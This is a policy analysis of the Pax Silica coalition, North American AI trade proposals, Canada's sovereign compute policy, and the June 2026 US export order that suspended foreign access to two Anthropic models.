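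The early joiners had different reasons. Qatar signed "as it races to catch up with Gulf neighbours on AI", according to a Middle East Eye headline. India had been left out in December, and Indian commentators worried that the country had missed its chance to influence a group of like-minded states. India signed about two months later, on the last day of an AI summit it was hosting. The Carnegie Endowment had expected India to join eventually, but not that quickly.

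India could join quickly because there was so little to negotiate. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would require candidates to be assessed before admission, whereas a candidate for Pax Silica only has to be invited and sign. This has let the group grow to 25 members in about eight months, but it also means that the group's size is little indication of how its members protect their technology.

The June summit in Washington brought in most of the remaining members. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that ten countries joined that week. The European Commission signed for the EU on June 25, alongside several member states. The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the decision as good for European business and as a contribution to "tech sovereignty", the EU's aim of depending less on foreign technology. Tao cites a Euronews report that France was among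 the most vocal skeptics and described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

Saudi Arabia and Bahrain are not among the members Tao names or the founders ITIF lists, and neither signed the second declaration in November. Taiwan attended the first meeting as a guest but is absent from the same lists. Without Taiwan's signature, the supply-chain alliance has an obvious gap. Many governments do not recognize Taiwan as a state, so it is easier to include as a guest than as a signatory, and Washington can work with TSMC and the Taiwanese authorities directly.

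### Membership and access to chips

Unlike the blocs in the proposals, Pax Silica does not itself give its members easier access to chips than outsiders have.

Joining Pax Silica does not exempt a country from US chip licensing, and Singapore is the clearest case. It was a founder and signed the second declaration on November 15, 2026. Four days later, the US Commerce Department put it on the list of countries that need a license for advanced chips. Qatar has signed both declarations, and its buyers still need licenses. Saudi Arabia's Humain won its large chip approval in November 2025, the month before Pax Silica was founded. Canada attended the founding only as a guest, but its companies can generally buy the same chips without a license.

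The UAE signed in January and gained its license exemptions in July, but BIS justified the exemptions mainly by the UAE's help in the war against Iran.

The State Department runs Pax Silica, and the Commerce Department issues export licenses. Commerce can take a country's membership into account, but it has not published any rule requiring it to. Governments that want chips therefore have to negotiate for them separately, and the declaration gives them no basis for challenging a refusal.

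### The AI Opportunity statement

At the June summit, Washington also presented a separate AI Opportunity statement, which is easy to confuse with the Pax Silica declaration. ITIF counts 35 countries that signed the statement, ten more than have signed the declaration. News reports that day gave the number as "over 30" and sometimes described all of those governments as one coalition.

The statement is about domestic AI policy. Its signatories favor wider access to AI, faster development and use, and better digital infrastructure. IANS (2026), in *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*, reports that Helberg presented it as a pro-growth rather than restrictive approach to AI policy. A country can sign it without joining a supply-chain group, screening investors or protecting any technology.

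Within two months, the State Department had prepared a letter telling all 35 signatories that they must choose between the US-led coalition and Beijing's competing framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). Some had presumably signed in June because the statement required so little of them. A government that wants American chips but sells most of its exports to China has good reason to avoid that choice, and a letter with no new offer is unlikely to persuade it.

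### The San Francisco Declaration

The second declaration came on November 15, 2026, at a "founders retreat" that Helberg convened in San Francisco. Its full title is the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The ten signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United States.

The ten signatories are the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India. None of the European Union members or Latin American countries that had joined Pax Silica signed. Support for American AI diplomacy shrinks as the commitments become more specific, from 35 governments behind a general statement in favor of AI to 25 behind a declaration on supply chains and ten behind a text that begins to define what its signatories should protect.

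Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the declaration's two definitions in detail. Each combines a list of things with a test of the harm their loss could cause.

**Sensitive technologies** are goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, production inputs and manufacturing capabilities essential to supply chains for super intelligence (SI), the Trump administration's term for AI. They include technologies that could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage, or endanger national and economic security if stolen, acquired or illegally transferred.

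**Critical infrastructure** means the physical and digital systems that support those supply chains and essential services, including ports, terminals, transport and logistics networks, communications, energy networks and digital management platforms. A system qualifies if disruption, degradation, hostile control or a data leak could seriously harm a participant's economy or essential services.

The definitions are far broader than anything in US chip rules. Those rules set numerical thresholds, but whether a port crane, a transformer factory or an engineer's know-how meets the San Francisco tests depends on how someone judges a possible harm. It is unclear, for example, whether a container terminal run by a Chinese company would count as critical infrastructure under hostile control.

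Starting with a broad definition has some merit because China's strongest leverage is in minerals and materials, which a definition limited to advanced chips would miss. Helberg told the *Financial Times* that chip designs, the machines that make chips and the ports that ship them may be in different countries, and that the participants had now agreed to treat their security as a shared responsibility. But a broad definition favors whichever country applies it first. The United States has the most detailed control lists and the most officials working on them, so other countries will probably start from its interpretation.

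The signatories also proposed five working groups:

1. Policy frameworks that promote innovation
2. Adoption of SI in important sectors of the economy
3. Cooperation on supply chains across all layers of the technology
4. Safe harbors and supply chain security hubs
5. SI security and resilience

The third and fifth groups could do work that an allied bloc needs, such as agreeing on which components to protect or how members should tell each other about suspicious buyers. The first two are closer to the AI Opportunity statement. The US government dislikes much of Europe's AI regulation, and a working group on "pro-innovation" policy would give it a regular opportunity to object.

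The declaration imposes no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations, and each participant has to decide on its own measures later, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix) adds in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) that the participants have no common control list and no binding system of joint export restrictions on China. The signatories do, however, call for stronger enforcement of national policies.

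### Europe's hesitation

Washington had wanted European signatures in San Francisco. Three days before the ceremony, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, to the term "superintelligence" and to possible limits on their freedom to regulate.

Phoenix, citing Euronews, reports that some member states asked for clear, objective criteria for what counts as sensitive or critical. They feared that without such criteria, Washington could use supply chain security as a reason to press its allies into new restrictions. The AI Diffusion Rule had recently caused them similar trouble by putting EU members in different tiers.

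The argument over the term "super intelligence" was about law as well as taste. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "artificial intelligence", and an international text that used a different term could create doubt about what it covered. Before the EU had signed anything, the Commission asked for a clarification and obtained a footnote in the final text stating that for some participants the term means artificial intelligence.

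On November 11, the member states authorized the Commission to negotiate. They were still coordinating among themselves on November 15, so the Commission had no mandate to sign at the ceremony. The *Financial Times* then reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to sign within the week.

There is no sign that they did. On November 25, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still described the signatories as the United States and nine other participants, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) gave the same ten on December 3. A later signature would matter most from the Netherlands, which is harder to replace than almost any of the ten because it is home to ASML.

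### The fund and the cargo platform

The State Department has announced at least $300 million for Pax Silica projects, but it is unclear how much of this, if any, it has spent.

The larger item is the Pax Silica Fund. On March 26, 2026, the department announced that it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure, and that it hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. Normally, Congress appropriates US foreign assistance, the department obligates it by signing a grant or contract, and the recipient is then paid. Bureaucracy Times searched for evidence of each step and could not establish that Congress had appropriated any money for the fund.

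Even if the department spends it all, $250 million is less than 1% of the cost of Stargate UAE. The fund could not buy a member much compute, but it could still be useful for minerals, where a modest public stake may persuade private lenders to back a mine or refinery.

The second project is a digital system for moving AI-related cargo. Helberg announced it in June as PaxPass, with a $50 million commitment. In August, the State Department invited applications to build a "Silicon Highway", starting in Panama. Both descriptions include cargo verification, AI risk assessment, faster processing and $50 million in funding, so they most likely refer to the same project and the same money.

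The system would collect cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records for a consignment, and use cryptography to make them hard to alter. Software would check the documents for discrepancies and estimate the risk. Approved shippers with low-risk cargo would get faster processing, and customs officers could concentrate on the rest. In The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026), Helberg describes the aim as reducing friction for trusted partners. The Iran war had given this some urgency by stopping ships in the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks.

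Faster customs clearance would be the first practical privilege that Pax Silica gave its members' companies. It might also help catch some smugglers, for example when a crate of servers arrives with a different weight or description than it had when it left port. But it would not help detect buyers who receive chips legally and then resell them, or Chinese companies that rent chips where they are installed.

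Partners will also want to know who can see the data, because anyone with full access to such a platform would have a detailed view of its users' trade in sensitive goods and could slow down a company by withholding trusted status. Customs decisions would remain subject to national law, but Bureaucracy Times found that the department had not yet settled every safeguard on matters such as how to correct errors and treat excluded companies.

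The program's records so far give little reason for confidence. Applicants had eight days to apply, from August 12 to August 20. The official listing allows up to three awards of up to $50 million each, but gives the program's total estimated funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times notes that this discrepancy does not prove the money was missing. By November 17, it had not been able to confirm that anyone had won an award or that work had begun.

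In a document accompanying its 2027 spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee asked for a State Department strategy that covers Pax Silica. The strategy would give Congress a first chance to ask what the money is for, but the request is not yet legally binding.

Other projects depend less on public money. The department announced a Pax Silica Investor Consortium in March and the Foundry School, a workforce program it will run with Stanford University, in June.

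### The Philippine industrial hub

The most controversial project is in the Philippines, where the two governments plan a Pax Silica Industrial Hub. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, compares its size to about 3,000 football fields (roughly 16 square kilometers). Plans for the country include AI data centers.

Filipinos demonstrated against Pax Silica outside the US embassy in Manila on August 13, 2026. By the San Francisco ceremony in November, protests against the hub had grown to tens of thousands of people.

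One dispute is over who would be in charge of the site. Seth (2026), in *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*, reports that Helberg responded in July to suggestions that the project could erode Manila's jurisdiction. The subject is sensitive in the Philippines, a former American colony where US military bases were a political issue for decades. Helberg's response evidently did not settle the dispute, since the largest protests came afterwards.

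The hub also has military implications, whether or not its planners intend them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs uses the Philippines as an example to argue that Pax Silica could change regional security arrangements. A large American-backed industrial site would give the United States more reason to defend the country, but it would also give China more reason to pay attention to it. After Iran's attacks on American data centers in the Gulf, even Filipinos who are not hostile to the United States could find that worrying.

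The protests expose a weakness in how Pax Silica has grown. A government can sign a two-page declaration without asking its voters, but building 16 square kilometers of factories and data centers requires land, electricity and years of political support. If the hub fails, other governments will think harder before offering a site. If Washington wants to rescue the hub, the most useful step would probably be to publish the terms, including whose courts and police have authority there.

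### A signal or a working partnership?

Skeptics can make a strong case that Pax Silica is mainly a signal. Its members have promised very little, none of its public money has visibly been disbursed, and one of its founders became subject to a new license requirement days after signing the second declaration. Bean's title predicts that it will under-deliver without further steps. The Atlantic Council considers the initiative novel, though not the first attempt at such a coalition, and leaves open whether it will work.

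The State Department sees the San Francisco Declaration as the turning point, saying that the coalition "cements its shared principles into a working partnership with a common baseline". There is some truth in this. The December text referred to sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure without defining either, while the November text defines both and proposes groups to work on them. The European negotiations over the definitions took weeks, which is also evidence that governments take the wording seriously.

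ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the declaration by arguing that it was never meant to work alone. It describes a hub-and-spoke model, with the United States at the center and a separate bilateral agreement for each partner. Washington can adapt each agreement to what the partner can contribute, such as minerals, chip factories, energy or engineers. A single treaty for Kazakhstan, Japan and Qatar would take years to negotiate and might suit none of them.

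The hub-and-spoke description fits how the group operates and explains why the declaration is so thin, but it weakens the claim that Pax Silica is a bloc. Each partner's access depends on its own relationship with Washington, and the partners owe each other very little. Japan, for example, has no duty to share anything with Qatar. If Washington cut off one member, the others would have no agreed grounds or procedure for objecting.

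For now, the skeptics have the stronger argument. Pax Silica has given Washington a list of willing governments and a regular reason to meet them, which has some value, but it has not visibly changed what any member can buy or must refuse to sell. It would be good evidence of change if the working groups published a shared list of technologies that members agree to protect, or if BIS wrote a license rule that treated signatories better than other countries. The license rule would do more to attract new members because it would make access to chips depend partly on membership.

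### China's response

China's government objects to the idea of such a group. According to Phoenix, a foreign ministry spokesperson said on November 16, the day after the San Francisco ceremony, that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive "small circles". Nine days later, Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, repeated the phrase and accused the signatories of politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security.

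The declaration restricts no trade, so "blockading" is an exaggeration. The word fits US export controls much better, but those began years before Pax Silica and apply whether or not anyone signs. The "small circle" is also becoming fairly large and now includes Kazakhstan, which borders China. Still, Beijing is right that the group is exclusive by design. Its members want to depend less on Chinese suppliers, and China has no way to join.

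Chinese commentary aimed at Europe has been more specific. In June, Ding Chun of Fudan University told the *Global Times* that European countries in Pax Silica could face American extraterritorial constraints on chips and AI equipment and might have to buy more American products. Joining does not oblige countries to accept such constraints or buy American products. But the United States already applies its rules to many chips made abroad, and the Europeans who objected to the San Francisco definitions had a similar but milder worry.

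China is offering an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Swedish essay *Har Sverige någon chans att hänga med i AI-utvecklingen?* (Vagerstam, 2026) describes Pax Silica and WAICO as the beginnings of two parallel AI ecosystems. According to the essay, the United States ties AI safety to supply chains and allies, while China offers other countries a safety framework whose norms China sets.

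The United States and China are less separated than the State Department's August letter suggests. At a summit on September 24, Presidents Trump and Xi extended their trade truce to January 10, 2027 and agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents that affect national security. Governments that the United States had told to pick a side could see that it was still making agreements with China. The EU has not formally had to choose. As of October 23, the Commission had received no formal invitation to join WAICO, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026).

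## Proposals for a North American bloc and Canada's position

Neither Canada nor Mexico signed the San Francisco Declaration, although they are the two largest US export markets and each sends about 75% of its exports to the United States. Some proposals, including one from OpenAI in 2024, would start an AI bloc with the United States, Canada and Mexico and add partners from other regions later. The three countries already have a treaty to build on, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the NAFTA trade agreement in 2020.

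### What each neighbor would bring

The United States has the chip designers and the frontier developers. *Economic Security in North America*, a proposal by Kilcrease and Gertz of the think tank CNAS, describes Canada as well suited to large data centers because it has abundant energy and a cold climate. Canada also has critical minerals, but a new mine reduces dependence on China only if someone outside China refines the ore.

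Canadian researchers did much of the early work on modern AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) credits Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto with showing that deep learning was viable, and Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal with advances in next-word prediction and attention, two foundations of today's language models. American companies then captured most of the commercial value by buying Canadian ventures and hiring Canadian-trained researchers. They did so without any AI treaty, so Canada's research probably gives it less bargaining power than its electricity does.

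Mexico is quickly becoming one of the main foreign suppliers of data center components, including printed circuit assemblies, to the United States. In 2024, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced that it was building a very large plant in Mexico to assemble servers that use Nvidia's chips.

### Chips bound for Canada and Mexico

US chip rules currently treat Canada and Mexico alike. Neither is on the D lists or among the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, so an exporter can generally send a thousand H100s to Toronto or Monterrey without a license, as long as the buyer and the end use raise no problem. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put Canada in the top tier and Mexico under a cap.

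Server assembly gives the United States a reason to care about Mexico's own export controls. For example, a plant in Guadalajara that builds servers with Nvidia chips from Taiwan can ship them freely to Texas, but it needs a US license to ship them to Kuwait, because the chips remain subject to US rules in Mexico. Washington relies on the plant to apply for that license, and partly on Mexican customs to notice if a crate goes somewhere else.

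Washington can offer licensing relief to a Gulf state, but that relief is a weaker bargaining tool with Canada and Mexico, which already have it for most purchases of AI chips. They lack any assurance that it will last, since BIS could end it by publishing a rule.

### Export controls in a trade agreement

Kilcrease and Gertz propose that the three governments sign an updated USMCA with commitments on economic security, and they have drafted the text. Each country would keep its own export control program, with enough staff and money to run it, and would need the legal power to control at least:

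- listed goods and technologies
- sales to particular buyers
- sales for particular uses
- the activities of its own nationals
- exports of services
- re-exports of goods made in or shipped through the country

All three countries already have export controls, but the United States can do more with its own. For example, it can block sales to named buyers and restrict technologies that no multilateral agreement covers. The power to control services could matter a great deal for AI because, depending on how Canada wrote its law, Canada could stop a Canadian cloud company from renting chips to a customer in China.

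In return, the three governments would make trade with each other easier by reducing licensing for trusted companies, simplifying repeat purchases and writing license exceptions that reflect their close security ties. They would also share information about individual licensing decisions and enforcement cases. If BIS turned down a suspicious buyer, Canadian and Mexican officials could hear about it before the buyer approached a company in their country.

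Under the proposal, Mexico would have to do the most on foreign investment. The United States and Canada already screen it, while Mexico was still considering a system when Kilcrease and Gertz wrote. Mexico would have to create one that could identify the ultimate owner behind an investment, block a deal, attach conditions and fine companies that broke them. Its neighbors would help with training and intelligence. Investors from the three countries would then get faster reviews.

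A "denial of benefits" clause would let the other governments exclude a Chinese-controlled company in Mexico from the fast track. In the public comments on which they based the paper, Kilcrease and Gertz also consider excluding every company controlled from outside North America. That might provoke less retaliation from Beijing because it would not single out China, but it would create paperwork for many harmless investors. Kilcrease and Gertz prefer the narrower clause. Canada should too, because it is courting Gulf investors and would not want the Canadian companies they control to lose the fast track.

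### Enforcement and new members

An Economic Security Committee of trade, security and intelligence officials would oversee the commitments. Its powers would depend on the kind of dispute. If Mexico passed an export control law but never hired anyone to enforce it, the United States could ask for consultations and then suspend some of Mexico's benefits, such as fast-track reviews. If a working Mexican agency approved a sale that Washington thought reckless, the United States could only ask to discuss it, and no outside panel could overturn the decision.

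Kilcrease and Gertz limit enforcement this way because governments want to keep control of their own national security decisions. This is probably the most enforcement that any of the three governments would accept. But a country could then be penalized for having no agency and not for having a lenient one, and once all three countries had agencies, lenient decisions would be the more likely way for chips to leak.

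The committee would also plan for Chinese retaliation. The proposal recommends language that signals resolve rather than a firm duty to respond together, which could backfire. Nearly all of the plan could go ahead under existing US law. The exception is a fund, paid for by new tariffs, that could support border protection, port security and similar work.

Adding members would be difficult because the USMCA, unlike NAFTA, has no clause for admitting new countries. All three governments would have to amend the treaty before a fourth could join. The proposal mentions coordinating some trade measures with outsiders, but it is mainly a plan for closer ties among the three current members.

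The same paper also proposes that the three countries sign a Technology Prosperity Deal, led by their science agencies, covering joint research, AI exports and research security. This would be easier to extend to other countries because the United States could sign similar deals one country at a time, as it already has with Britain, Japan and South Korea. However, such deals create much weaker obligations than a treaty chapter.

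Another proposal would create a North American digital trade body, NADICI. Digital trade is a separate subject from chip licensing, and the USMCA already has binding rules on it. These protect cross-border data flows and generally stop a member from requiring companies to use computing facilities on its territory. A digital trade body could help a Mexican bank work out whether it may use an AI service run from Texas, but it could not guarantee chips for the bank's data center, because BIS decides whether to allow chip exports under US law.

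### The 2026 review of the USMCA

The USMCA runs for 16 years. Extending it to 2042 required all three members to agree at a review in July 2026, but the United States refused on July 1. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that Washington "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form" (Lawder, 2026, *US declines to extend North American trade deal*).

The agreement nevertheless remains in force until 2036, as CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico* (2026) explains. The three countries will review it every year and can still agree to extend it. As before, any member can leave on six months' notice.

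The immediate effect on AI was small. The rules on data flows and the location of computing facilities did not change, and the review added no commitments on export controls or investment screening. Chip licensing was also unaffected because it never depended on the agreement.

The United States scheduled further talks with Mexico for later in July, on rules of origin and economic security. A senior official told Reuters that one aim was to keep other countries from benefiting from access to the USMCA. The denial-of-benefits clause has a similar purpose, so part of the CNAS plan could still be adopted through an agreement between the United States and Mexico. That agreement would cover Mexico's server plants but exclude Canada, which has the spare electricity.

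Relations with Canada worsened. *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that by November the United States was charging a 50% tariff on about US$20 billion of Canadian goods. Kilcrease and Gertz had instead suggested that Washington pause or reduce some tariffs during the review to show that it would keep its promises. In the original negotiations, Washington had given both neighbors commitments about relief from future national security tariffs, but its later use of those tariffs made them doubt the value of such commitments.

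Kilcrease and Gertz found that both neighbors were willing to align closely with the United States on China, but also feared having to face Chinese retaliation alone if Washington softened its position. Since then, the United States has opened the way for H200 sales to China and extended its trade truce with Beijing.

### Canada's own compute

Canada attended Pax Silica's founding as a guest and is reportedly an observer. This fits the foreign policy of "variable geometry" that Prime Minister Mark Carney set out at Davos in January 2026, under which Canada would join different coalitions for different issues and build more strength at home. Carney does not want countries to have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies).

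The AI Compute Access Fund, which pays part of Canadian companies' computing bills, is the clearest sign of what Ottawa means by strength at home. In the first phase, from March 2025, the fund covered 67% of eligible costs whether the cloud provider was Canadian or the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company, as long as the computers and data were in Canada. According to McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, the C$1 billion version announced in November 2026 covers up to 80% if the provider is Canadian-owned, makes its decisions in Canada and keeps the data there, but only up to 50% for a foreign company's subsidiary.

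After the subsidy, a startup with an eligible bill of C$1 million would pay C$500,000 at Microsoft's Canadian subsidiary and C$200,000 at a Canadian-owned provider. The Canadian provider could therefore charge two and a half times as much before the startup would save money by switching. This strongly protects an infant industry, but it could become an expensive way to support inefficient companies. Ottawa is also less likely to break the USMCA's digital trade rules by offering a subsidy than by banning foreign clouds.

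Subsidies do not help if there is no compute to buy. Data center developers need large, reliable customers before banks will finance construction, so they prefer an established foreign company to a startup with little cash. In its 2026 budget, the Canadian government promised to help domestic AI companies get access to 500 MW of compute capacity through backstops and purchase agreements. The government appears likely to pool the demand of several small companies and guarantee payment for the capacity, according to *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026).

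Canada now has about 300 MW of AI data center capacity. At the density Humain plans in Saudi Arabia, another 500 MW would hold roughly 160,000 chips. Sean Mullin, who helped design Canada's earlier C$2 billion compute strategy, told BetaKit that that much capacity would be a lot today but perhaps only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. Private plans are already larger. The telecom company Bell wants to build a 1.2-gigawatt site in Saskatchewan, and Meta has committed C$13 billion to a data center in Alberta, more than six times the strategy's budget.

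Ottawa will also invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Nvidia is among the private investors announced alongside the government.

### Money from the Gulf

Data centers on this scale cost more than Ottawa has been willing to spend. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told The Logic that American cloud companies are important but that Canada needs alternatives. He said it should look for "pockets of capital" abroad, including in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Canada has since signed several agreements with the UAE.

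| Date | Agreement | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Memorandum on AI and digital infrastructure | A framework for investment, shared expertise and work on safe AI | Signed |
| November 2025 | Investment protection agreement | Predictable rules for each country's investors in the other | Signed; not yet in force in March 2026 |
| November 2025 | Emirati investment pledge | C$70 billion (US$50 billion) for Canada | No timeline at the announcement |
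| October 2026 | Trade agreement | Lower tariffs and wider market access | Signed; expected to take effect in 2027 |
| October 2026 | Defense memorandum | Joint exercises, cyber security and information exchange | Signed |

The AI memorandum commits Canada and the United Arab Emirates to very little. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes successful visit to the Gulf to strengthen trade ties* (2025) mentions no sum of money, amount of compute or security duties. The Emirati announcement, which Zawya published, says the memorandum's purpose is to "explore opportunities" in data centers and AI projects. Neither government has promised the other chips, and either would have to rely on American suppliers to do so.

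The C$70 billion pledge is more substantial, but it is not limited to AI. When the Prime Minister of Canada described talks with Emirati investors, he mentioned critical minerals, energy and ports as well as AI. Global News noted that his office gave no schedule for the money. The first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus costs US$30 billion, so at that price the pledge would pay for about 1.7 gigawatts if all of it went to AI computing.

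The research ties are more definite. Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, is working with Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute on AI architecture. The trade agreement between Canada and the UAE mainly covers goods and services, though the Prime Minister of Canada expects it to bring Emirati money into data centers. The two governments negotiated it in 47 days, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new Strategic Partnership with the UAE* (2026). The USMCA lets its members end the pact with a partner that enters a free trade agreement with a "non-market" country such as China, but the UAE is not in that category.

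Gulf companies have another reason to build in Canada. Humain needs a US license to receive advanced chips in Riyadh but would generally not need one in Alberta, because the headquarters test does not cover Saudi companies. If many Gulf companies used Canada this way, Washington would probably look at the arrangement more closely.

Gulf ownership also fits awkwardly with Canada's idea of sovereignty. A data center owned and controlled by an Emirati company would qualify only for the 50% subsidy, as would one owned by Microsoft. Ottawa could avoid this by asking Gulf funds to lend money or take minority stakes, but the funds may want more control in exchange for billions of dollars.

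### Sovereignty and existing dependence

Canadians who oppose closer integration fear that Washington would write the rules and Canada would have to enforce them. Ottawa might have to refuse a customer or an investor because of an American judgment about China, and Canada would then face the retaliation. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Canada does not "want to be reliant on hyperscalers that are south of the border". In June 2026, the US government had Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models, which made the fear less abstract.

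Keeping data in Canada does not remove American influence over it, because under the CLOUD Act of 2018 US authorities can demand data from an American company even if the company stores it abroad. Canada's new test, based on who owns the provider, is therefore more sensible than the old one, which was based only on where the computers were.

Supporters of integration reply that Canada already depends on the United States. Its data centers run mostly on American-designed chips, and the criteria for "sovereign" compute, as far as McIntyre describes them, concern the cloud provider and the data, not the chips. A Canadian-owned company running Nvidia hardware would qualify. On this view, Canada would still be dependent outside a bloc and would lose a chance to influence rules that will affect it anyway.

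The reply is right about chips but weaker on cloud services. If Washington cut Canada off, a Canadian provider could keep running the chips it already owned. Canada would gradually fall behind, but its hospitals and banks would not lose service overnight. That protection is worth some expense, but the Council on Foreign Relations points out that sovereign compute will probably cost more than renting American capacity, and that the money could instead help companies adopt AI.

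Canada's promised influence is also uncertain. The CNAS proposal would give Canada a seat on a committee, but BIS would still write US chip rules. Washington would have to bind itself to make membership attractive, for example by promising to consult Canada before imposing a new license requirement. The tariffs of 2026 give Ottawa reason to doubt even that promise.

For now, Canada can get most chips without a license and has few obligations in return, so it has no urgent reason to join any bloc. It could still benefit from tightening its own export controls. Singapore signed both Pax Silica declarations but lost its license-free access anyway because BIS considered it a diversion risk. If smugglers began using Canadian data centers or Mexican server plants, signing a declaration would probably not protect either country from the same treatment, but a record of catching smugglers might.

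## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. The order treated Canada and China alike, even though Canadian companies can buy most American AI chips without a license. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Commerce lifted the order 18 days later.

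### From the order to its reversal

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and refused many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity.

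Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic now needed a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States who were not permanent residents. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and that the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

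The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said that other public models had the same abilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but it had refused.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
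|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 US institutions |
| July 1 | The public, worldwide | Approved US organizations, with wider access under discussion |

Some American agencies may have kept access throughout. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that US officials and company executives said the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's most advanced models after the shutdown.

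On June 26, Commerce exempted a list of approved organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) that the list included major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered these organizations' foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A French engineer at a listed American bank could therefore use Mythos 5, while a French bank could not. Mythos 5 came back before the other suspended model, despite having fewer safeguards, because Commerce could vet a hundred organizations but not the whole public.

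### What Anthropic agreed to

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocks the reported problem in more than 99% of cases. The safeguard also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic made four commitments to the US government:

- Government evaluators will get early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
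- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about serious failures of its safeguards and about patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and compute for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for testing and security.

It is hard to tell how much of this the government gained by blocking the models. Anthropic had already worked with US agencies on testing for nearly two years and describes the commitments as partly a continuation of that work. The commitments also give allied governments no rights. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else.

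### How using a model became an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without a draft rule or public comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Commerce cited two powers for the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a BIS regulation lets it require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce had never used these powers to cover all foreigners worldwide. Other agencies did not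 review the order, and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that no such review was necessary, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

The harder legal question is whether anything was exported. When an engineer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on the server, and the engineer sees only the answer. Commerce could argue in three ways that this is an export:

1. **The weights are controlled technology.** This is the most natural use of export law, but ordinary users never receive the weights. A control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, because US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.
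2. **The answers are controlled technology.** US rules cover information necessary to develop or use certain items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. Most answers would not, and Commerce did not say which controlled items it had in mind.
3. **Access is itself a release of the model.** Commerce appears to have relied on this argument, since it restricted all use of the two models by foreigners.

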